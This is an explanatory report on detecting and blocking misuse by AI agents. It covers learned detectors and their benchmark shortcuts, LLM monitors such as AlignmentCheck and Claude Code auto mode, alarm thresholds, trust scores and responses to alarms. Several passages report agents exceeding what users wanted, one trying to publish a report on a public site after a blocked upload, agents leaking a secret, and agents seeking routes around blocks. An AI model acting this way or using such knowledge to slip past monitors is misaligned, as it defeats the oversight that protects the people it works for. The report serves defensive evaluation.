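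The detectors' rankings reverse because unfamiliar tools produce inputs the detectors weren't trained on. The regression with tool counts learned all its weights together. If many of the training attacks involved payments, for instance, the payment count could get a large weight and some measure of behaviour only a small one. Without the tool counts, the remaining weights detect misuse poorly. The behaviour-only regression was trained without tool names, so its weights work better on unfamiliar tools.

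The missing counts also raise every session's score. A session with only unfamiliar tools has a count of zero for every known tool, a pattern absent from the training data. In a test on whole areas of work left out of that data, the zero counts alone multiplied the regression's estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, compared with a session with average tool use. The detector then flagged most legitimate sessions.

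The GRU has a similar flaw. It represents each tool by a list of numbers learned during training, with one extra list for "unknown tool". The training data contained only known tools, so the GRU never learned values for the extra list.

Hiding some tool names during training, a technique called dropout, gives a detector practice with unknown tools. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each name with "unknown tool" with a probability of 20%. The GRU's false positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and the GRU handled known tools no worse than before. Dropout takes little effort to add, and anyone who trains such a detector should probably use it. But with no known tools, the improved GRU still ranked sessions less accurately than the behaviour-only regression.

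Dropout also doesn't solve the threshold problem. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet, which reads the text of each step and so has no special input for unknown tools. In AgentDrift's usual test, it flagged 0.1% of legitimate sessions. When they trained it without one area of work and tested it on that area, it flagged 4.6% of legitimate sessions in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. In banking, the threshold was too high instead, and recall fell to 34.5%.

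An operator might try to correct the threshold with a sample of unlabelled local sessions. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions, choosing a threshold that restored the usual number of alarms. The regression with tool counts still flagged 22–31% of legitimate sessions. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, the ordinary GRU would have caught only 12–27% of those attacks. Operators therefore seem to need some labelled local sessions.

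AgentDrift is an extreme case because its five areas of work have no tools in common. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one area of AgentDojo at a time, the two regressions did not consistently switch rank. They are unlikely to cross near 50% elsewhere, but the cause could affect any detector that uses tool names.

### A new benchmark

A detector faces a harder test when the tools, tasks and data source all change at once. Abbasi and colleagues tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on recorded AgentDojo sessions. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. For comparison, they trained the same designs on AgentDojo and tested them on AgentDojo tasks held out from training.

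| Detector, tested on AgentDojo | AUROC, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| GRU | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Word counts | 0.52 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing. The regression with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the legitimate sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. A lack of evidence in the AgentDojo sessions may partly explain the failure of the behaviour-only regression, which reached only 0.74 even when trained on AgentDojo (right-hand column). But it can't explain the failure of the detectors that read text, because the same designs worked after training on AgentDojo.

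The word-count detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, even though it only weights the words and pairs of words in a session and doesn't represent what an agent is or what a tool does. What it learned from AgentDrift was useless on AgentDojo.

The detector had learned patterns in how the researchers wrote their datasets. In AgentDrift, the strongest sign of a harmless session was the word "2026". It appears in 74% of harmless training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones, presumably because the language model that wrote the dataset had different instructions for each type. Removing all digits barely changed the score, because many other words also distinguished the two types.

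A different shortcut works in AgentDojo, because one of five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appears in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the legitimate ones. Searching for those phrases alone gives an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 94.7% of sessions in which the attack failed, so the search mainly detects planted text and doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it.

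High scores within either benchmark, including those of published detectors, may therefore partly reflect such wording. The transfer test shows that a company can't assume a detector it buys will work on its own agents just because the detector has an excellent AgentDrift score. A detector trained on the company's own records might still work there. The test can't show which difference between the two benchmarks caused the failure, because they also differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful hijack.

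Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a smaller version of the same problem in detectors that use a language model's internal activity to identify malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets and compared ordinary testing with tests on a dataset that the detector had never seen. For one model, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector could score well by recognizing the dataset rather than malicious content. Standard methods for reducing a detector's dependence on the source dataset did not eliminate the drop.

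Detectors can also rest on features that an attacker influences, so good results against fixed attacks may not hold against someone who adapts.

### A monitor trained on neither benchmark

AlignmentCheck is a prompt for a language model, so it has no training set whose quirks it could learn. It is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's set of open-source defences. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called the monitor "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*, although Meta was already using LlamaFirewall in its own products.

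Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt on two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models' input included the tool names and arguments but not the tools' results, so it never contained the planted text. A session counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any of its steps.

| Benchmark | Underlying model | AUROC | Hijacked sessions flagged | Legitimate sessions flagged | Precision at 2% misuse |
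|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| AgentDrift | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AgentDrift | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

On AgentDojo, both versions did far better than any detector trained on AgentDrift. This makes sense because comparing an action with the user's request should depend less on a dataset's wording. The approach resembles Shavit's audit, except that a language model judges every step instead of writing a plan once.

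The monitor also distinguished successful hijacks from failed attempts fairly well. With Claude, it flagged only 6.3% of the 4,987 AgentDojo sessions in which the attack failed. Llama flagged 21.2% of them, and the word-count detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%.

Most of the monitor's alarms would still be false if 2% of sessions contained misuse. On AgentDojo, the two underlying models, Claude and Llama, had almost the same AUROC, but Claude's precision was more than three times Llama's because it flagged far fewer legitimate sessions. On AgentDrift, Claude flagged more legitimate sessions than Llama did. An operator would have expected a false positive rate of 3.8% after testing only on AgentDojo, but 31.3% after testing only on AgentDrift.

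These figures have some biases. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the prompt's design may suit that benchmark. Llama 3.3 also generated AgentDrift's sessions, so their familiar style may affect its results. Claude refused to answer some queries, and the monitor counts a refusal as an alarm. Without the refusals, Claude's false positive rate on AgentDojo would be 2.8%. The 32% precision is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%) because the test included only 392 legitimate sessions.

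### Tests on real work

Anthropic uses a similar monitor in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its coding agent. A language model reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work.

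This rate looks much better than AlignmentCheck's partly because it is measured per call, while AlignmentCheck's is measured per session, and each session gives the monitor several chances to make a mistake. Ordinary coding work probably also contains fewer suspicious-looking actions than AgentDrift's test set.

The system did worse on real misuse than on synthetic misuse. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The two sets contain different kinds of misuse, so the gap doesn't measure realism alone, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The real cases were harder because the monitor had to determine whether the user had agreed to the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misclassified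 the action as approved by the user. Synthetic data theft seldom raises the question of approval, because no user wants it.

A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), compared auto mode with human approval. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which a single permission prompt showed a dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). In 800 cases only auto mode stopped the command, and in six only the tester did.

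Testing people and auto mode on the same commands is a good design, because neither can benefit from an easier set. However, the experiment did not compare how often they refused safe commands, so a control that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also makes the product, and people who know they are working in a test environment may be less careful. The result is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands too readily, but it doesn't show which control catches more misuse for the same amount of interrupted work.

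### Comparing the three controls at equal cost

A fair test of a fixed limit, per-tool rules and a learned detector would set all three to disrupt legitimate work equally, then compare how much misuse each stops. A company with a few months of records could run this test on its office assistant.

*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026), a study of web applications, is a useful precedent. It compares seven methods of detecting requests that fetch a record the user has no right to see. They include written rules, a fixed limit of five different records and a method that learns from past requests. Every method processes the same requests in the same order, and receives the outcome of each one only after classifying it. The study also reports the share of requests each method allows, blocks or sends for review.

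The company would first divide its records by date. It could use the earliest sessions to write the rules and train the detector, a later group to set the limit and threshold, and the most recent group for the final test. This matches real use, where a control is always applied to work newer than its training data. Because the test sessions would include some new tasks and tools, the company should report tool coverage and give separate results for sessions with new tools.

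It would then stage misuse in matched pairs. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses this idea to test language models that act as safety filters, presenting each operation in four situations with different permissions. For the office assistant, each staged attack needs a legitimate partner that looks as similar as possible:

| Case | Misuse | Legitimate partner |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads 400 files after a planted instruction | The employee asks for an index of the archive |
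| B | The assistant emails a confidential file to an attacker | The employee asks the assistant to email the file to a new lawyer |
| C | The assistant pays 2% too much every day for a month | A supplier adds a genuine 2% fee for a month |

A control gets credit for a pair only if it blocks the misuse and allows the matching legitimate action. A control that blocks everything or nothing therefore scores zero. On one set of 24 pairs in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, three models judged both actions correctly in 4, 20 and 23 pairs, so this scoring can separate good filters from poor ones.

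The next step is to equalise the cost. The company could define it as the share of legitimate sessions in which a control blocks or delays at least one call. Per-tool rules are the awkward part, because they have no threshold to turn up or down. The easiest solution is to measure the rules first and match the other two controls to them. Suppose the rules interrupt 3% of the legitimate sessions in the middle group. The company would then set the others as follows:

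| Control | What the company adjusts | Setting for a 3% cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Calls per minute | The lowest limit that at most 3% of legitimate sessions exceed |
| Per-tool rules | Nothing | The rules as written |
| Learned detector | Threshold for the anomaly score | The score that 97% of legitimate sessions stay at or below |

This makes the comparison fair to the fixed limit. A guessed limit, such as 30 calls a minute, might interrupt almost nobody and catch almost nothing, which would make any alternative look good. If the limit covers several tools, the 3% has to apply to all of its caps together. The company could repeat the comparison with looser rules, such as exempting local file reads, to see whether the ranking changes when there are fewer interruptions.

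After that, the settings have to stay fixed. The company runs all three controls on the final group of sessions and on the staged pairs, and again reports the share of legitimate sessions each control interrupts. If the learned detector now interrupts 8% instead of 3%, the increase shows how quickly the threshold goes out of date. The staged pairs should run with a live agent, which can respond to refusals. Each control needs a fresh copy of the test environment so that one control's refusals don't affect the next.

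An interruption can be a one-second delay, a request for approval or an abandoned task, so the company should also measure how many tasks the agent completes and how long they take. If two controls each interrupt 3% of sessions, one that stops the work is more disruptive than one that only asks a question.

Case C needs separate treatment because the misuse is spread over many sessions, so the natural unit is a month of payments to one supplier. The company would compare controls by the share of legitimate supplier-months they interrupt and the money lost before they react. Counting the thirty payments as thirty separate attacks would give a control credit for catching the last one, after most of the money is gone.

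Testing more sessions makes the comparison more precise. If a control interrupts 3% of 1,000 legitimate sessions, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.0% to 4.3%, which is too wide to confirm that two controls interrupt legitimate sessions equally often. With 10,000 sessions, it is about 2.7% to 3.4%. For misuse, if a control catches 80 of 100 staged examples of a case, the interval for its recall is 71% to 87%. Because all the controls are tested on the same examples, the company can also count those that one control caught and another missed, as in Anthropic's experiment. This can reveal a real difference even when the two intervals overlap.

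The company should calculate recall separately for each kind of misuse. A fixed limit might catch most loops and no misdirected emails, and an average of the two would depend on how many of each it had staged. The company can then calculate precision from each recall and the measured false positive rate, at several plausible rates of misuse, such as 0.1%, 1% and 2% of sessions.

Finally, the test should include a combination of all three controls, adjusted so that together they interrupt no more than 3% of legitimate sessions. Adding a detector without adjusting the rules would almost always catch more misuse, but it would also interrupt more work. Keeping the same limit on interruptions shows whether adding the detector catches more misuse than making the rules stricter.

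## What happens after an alarm

A company can respond to an alarm by doing anything from logging it to revoking all the agent's permissions. The response determines how many false alarms the company can tolerate, because a false alarm that makes the agent retry once does much less damage than one that ends an afternoon's work.

Let $p$ be the precision of the alarms, $L$ the loss from one case of misuse, $s$ the share of real misuse that the response stops, and $c$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if $psL$ is greater than $(1-p)c$, which means

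$$p > \frac{c}{c+sL}.$$

Suppose a case of misuse costs $200 on average and the response always stops it. If a false alarm costs $0.10 for a retry, precision has to exceed 0.05% for the response to be worthwhile. If it costs $5 to interrupt an employee, the minimum precision is 2.4%, and if it costs $50 because the session ends, the minimum is 20%. A detector with a precision of 7.6%, like the logistic regression at 2% misuse, could justify asking the employee but not ending the session. The minimum also depends on the possible loss. If one case could cost $50,000, ending the session would be worthwhile at a precision of 0.1%.

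### Five ways to respond

| Response | Delay to legitimate work | Effect on real misuse | Undoing a mistaken response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the call | None | None until somebody reads the log | Nothing to undo |
| Refuse the call | Usually seconds | Stops that call, but the agent may try another way | The agent retries or the user repeats the task |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | Seconds | May stop a loop, but a hijacked agent can persist | The agent proposes the call again |
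| Ask a person | Minutes or hours | Stops the call if the person notices the problem | The person approves the call late |
| Withdraw permissions | Until somebody restores them | Stops all further calls that need them | Restoring access is easy, but the work has stopped |

Logging takes the least effort of any response, and it suits actions that somebody can reverse later. But it prevents very little if nobody reads the log for weeks, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

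Refusing a call disrupts little if the agent can continue. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Anthropic says a false positive therefore leads to one retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

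*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for other routes by design. The instruction not to work around the block is therefore necessary. Agents also look for other routes after ordinary errors. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused that call and asked the user what to do next.

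Asking the agent to reconsider, as RATION does, is almost as cheap as refusing, but it suits loops and mistakes better than hijacks.

A person can consider facts that no rule covers, but people become less attentive as prompts accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. If $s$ in the formula is the overall refusal rate of 13.6%, an interruption that costs $5 requires a precision of about 16% instead of 2.4%, so the detector with 7.6% precision is no longer precise enough. This may be too pessimistic, because the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, and someone who sees only alarms might read them more carefully.

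Each false alarm can make the reviewer less likely to catch the next real case. The form of the approval request may matter too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from the action.

Reviewers may also fail to answer. AWS recommends human approval for actions such as outgoing email and payments, with a time limit and someone else to contact if it runs out, so that an unanswered request doesn't block a legitimate action.

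### From calls to sessions

A false positive rate per call can look low and still disturb most sessions. If the detector flags each legitimate call with probability $F$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of $n$ calls is

$$1-(1-F)^n.$$

With $F = 5\%$ and $n = 23$, this is $1 - 0.95^{23}$, or 69%. To bring it down to 5%, the rate per call would have to fall to 0.22%.

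Raghav (October 2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested this in practice. An agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share, and a second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. In the main test, the first agent leaked it in 38 of 89 sessions. The detector scored each call before the agent wrote anything, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of calls in sessions where nobody asked for the secret.

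Sessions without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of these sessions had at least one alarm. This is below the expected 69% because false alarms tended to occur in the same sessions. A rate of 59% is still far too high if every alarm stops the agent.

Raghav then chose a stricter threshold, so that only about one leak-free session in 20 had an alarm.

| | Threshold set per call | Threshold set per session |
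|---|---|---|
| Leaking calls flagged | 82% | 21% |
| Calls flagged in sessions without a leak | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Sessions without a leak that had an alarm | 59% | About 5% |

Under the stricter threshold, 26% of the leaking sessions had an alarm by the time of the leak. The share of leaking calls that were themselves flagged was slightly lower, because the alarm sometimes came from an earlier call in the session. This threshold reduced interruptions to a tolerable level but missed about three-quarters of the leaks.

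Even these results are optimistic, because Raghav set the stricter threshold on the sessions used to test it. A threshold set on the training sessions raised an alarm in 29% of leak-free sessions instead of 5%. The detector also flagged almost every disclosure the agent made just after reading the secret, including disclosures the operator had allowed. An assistant whose job includes sharing such information would set off many more false alarms.

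Longer sessions are more likely to include a false alarm. Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one false alarm in 9% of sessions with 23 independent calls, but in 55% of sessions with 200. An agent that works for hours can easily make 200 calls, which is a good reason for auto mode to return the refusal to the agent instead of ending the session. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include a refusal, but the figure doesn't separate false alarms from correct refusals.

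### AgentCap's trust score

Some systems take permissions away gradually as alarms accumulate. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes one that issues a signed token for each call it approves. In the paper's banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. To get a token, the agent must have a high enough trust score and pass checks on the call's arguments and the agent's earlier steps.

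The score, $t$, lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. With the default settings, it changes after each outcome:

$$t' = \begin{cases} t + 0.01(1-t) & \text{after a normal outcome} \\ 0.7t & \text{after an anomaly} \end{cases}$$

An anomaly is either a call that AgentCap refuses or a completed call that the operator's own system labels as anomalous.

| Anomalies in a row | Trust score | Effect |
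|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Normal permissions |
| 1 | 0.56 | Write access remains, unless a tool requires a higher score |
| 2 | 0.392 | The agent loses write access |
| 3 | 0.274 | AgentCap revokes all permissions and isolates the agent |

Three false alarms in a row would therefore disable a legitimate agent. In the banking example, one could be enough, because the payment tool requires a score of at least 0.8. After one false alarm, the score is 0.56 and AgentCap refuses the next payment. The refusal counts as another anomaly and lowers the score to 0.392. If the agent tries once more, the score falls to 0.274 and AgentCap isolates it. If the agent instead stopped requesting payments and did other work, it would need 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8.

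False alarms that are spread out can also disable the agent. If every twentieth call is a false alarm, the average spacing at a 5% rate, the score recovers between alarms by less than each alarm lowers it. It drops to 0.387 after 60 calls, by which point the agent has lost write access, and falls just below 0.3, the level for isolation, after 140. With one false alarm every 250 calls, or 0.4%, the score would return to about 0.97 before each new alarm, so whether the rule is workable depends on the detector's false alarm rate.

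Slow recovery prevents a hijacked agent from regaining its permissions with a few harmless calls. But it also lets an attacker disable an agent by planting instructions that provoke three refusals. An isolated agent cannot recover by itself, because it gets no tokens and so cannot complete the normal calls that recovery requires.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with 23 combinations of settings. It isolated a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies and always allowed the one legitimate request in each trial. However, they did not test a legitimate agent that repeatedly triggers false alarms, which is the case an operator would worry about most.

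On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The completion rate for tasks without attacks also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. The tests used all of AgentCap's checks together, so they don't show whether the trust score contributed anything.

Microsoft has a similar feature in its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026. Its trust scores run from 0 to 1,000, fall after violations and can recover. The toolkit also has a switch that stops an agent immediately. Microsoft's announcement gives no figures on how often the toolkit stops legitimate agents.

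### Google's detector reports, and a separate policy blocks

Google introduced Agent Anomaly Detection in a private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, simple statistical and machine-learning detectors first pick out unusual sessions. A reasoning step then examines those sessions and explains its verdict, and a third layer looks at individual tool calls. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down. However, the overview doesn't describe any way for the system to block a call.

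The findings go to Google's Security Command Center, where a security team can review them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reports that each finding has a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to list 100 stock items at a time, and the agent calls the inventory tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No single call breaks a rule, but the pattern is unusual, like the 400 file reads in case A. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic.

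Google Cloud also gives each flagged session a confidence score from 0 to 1, meant to indicate how likely the anomaly is to be real. The documentation includes no recall, precision or false positive rate, so a customer can't tell whether 80% of sessions scored 0.8 are real anomalies.

Google blocks calls with a different product, semantic governance policies. A language model compares each proposed call with the user's request and with rules written in plain English. If the model judges that a call fails either check, the system removes the call and returns a reason to the agent. In Google Cloud's example, a rule against automatic refunds above $75 would block a refund of $89.

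According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Google warns that the model's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before enforcement. The system also doesn't check responses that the agent's model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Enforcing a limit of $75 doesn't require a language model, because ordinary code can compare two numbers and will reach the same verdict every time.

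### AWS's log-only mode

AWS lets an operator test a new rule on real work without enforcing it. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the system evaluates the new rule alongside the active ones but only records the result. It counts how often the rule matched and how often it would have changed the decision. The second count is more useful because it excludes calls that an active rule already blocks.

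Suppose a company tests its rule against emailing confidential files to unapproved addresses in log-only mode. After two weeks, the log contains 12 emails that the rule would have blocked, all to the same outside lawyer. The company can add the lawyer to the approved list before anyone loses any work, then start enforcing the rule. If problems appear later, it can switch the rule back to log-only mode.

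A company can use the same method to choose a threshold. AWS suggests starting with a plausible value, such as 0.7, and collecting scores for days or weeks. If the company has no labels, it can review samples with high, medium and low scores and adjust the threshold.

AWS treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. That is reasonable, but such a rule may also never catch any misuse. Log-only mode, like a replay of old records, can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, and the new rule doesn't protect the company during the trial. AWS's guide describes how to measure precision and recall but gives no figures for either.

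### Which controls should block

Errors in a written rule are usually easier to find and correct than errors in a learned score, so it makes sense to let the rules block and use the score mainly for review. For the office assistant, the order could look like this:

| Layer | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | A payment above $5,000 | Refuse |
| Per-tool rules | A confidential file going to an unapproved address | Refuse or ask the employee |
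| Learned score above a lenient threshold | An unusual recipient | Send to review, and hold the call if nobody could undo it |
| Learned score above a strict threshold | A session very unlike past work | Suspend write access until a person restores it |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar order. Rules that forbid an action take priority, rules that permit low-risk actions come next, and a person decides the rest. The paper sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

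Permissive rules can undermine the later layers, because a call that a rule has approved never reaches the detector. Auto mode applies the user's permission rules before its classifier, but sets aside rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. This exception matters because, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written rules to pre-approve shell commands, and many of those rules allowed almost anything.

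Anthropic has tested a two-stage check in auto mode. A fast filter checks each call that the rules don't settle, and a slower reasoning step reviews the calls the filter flags.

| | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Going by Anthropic's figures, the filter would stop 850 of 10,000 ordinary calls, and the reasoning step would then clear 810 of them. But the reasoning step also cleared some real misuse, which more than doubled the share of overreach that got through. In Shavit's smaller test, a reasoning model cleared a quarter of the flagged benign calls without clearing any harmful ones.

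Raghav's results support using separate thresholds for review and for stopping the agent, but Raghav tested the thresholds without a reviewer. Having a second detector check the same input didn't help. When both had to agree before the agent stopped, the best pair caught nine of the 38 leaks, compared with ten for the original detector alone. Raghav recommends a reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted message, but did not test one.

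None of these studies tests the full sequence, from hard limits to human review of learned scores. The evidence comes from separate tests of its parts, with different agents and kinds of misuse.

### How much time each case allows

In case A, the assistant tries to read 400 files in one minute, and the fixed limit blocks every read after the 30th. These refusals are a useful signal, and AWS recommends an alarm for sudden increases in them. If the files are still inside the company, it doesn't have to stop the session immediately. It can hold outgoing mail while somebody checks whether the employee asked for an index.

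Case B allows no such delay. A confidential file sent to an outside address can't be reliably recovered, so analysing the log afterwards is too late. The system has to use the per-tool rule or the learned score to hold the email before it is sent. If the recipient turns out to be the company's new lawyer, the email is only delayed briefly.

In case C, the assistant overpays a supplier by $20 a day for a month. A detector that reports at the end of the day is fast enough, because each day's delay costs only another $20. Withdrawing the assistant's access to payments after the first alarm would be excessive, since it would also stop payments to every other supplier. The company can instead hold payments to that supplier and ask somebody to compare them with the original invoices.
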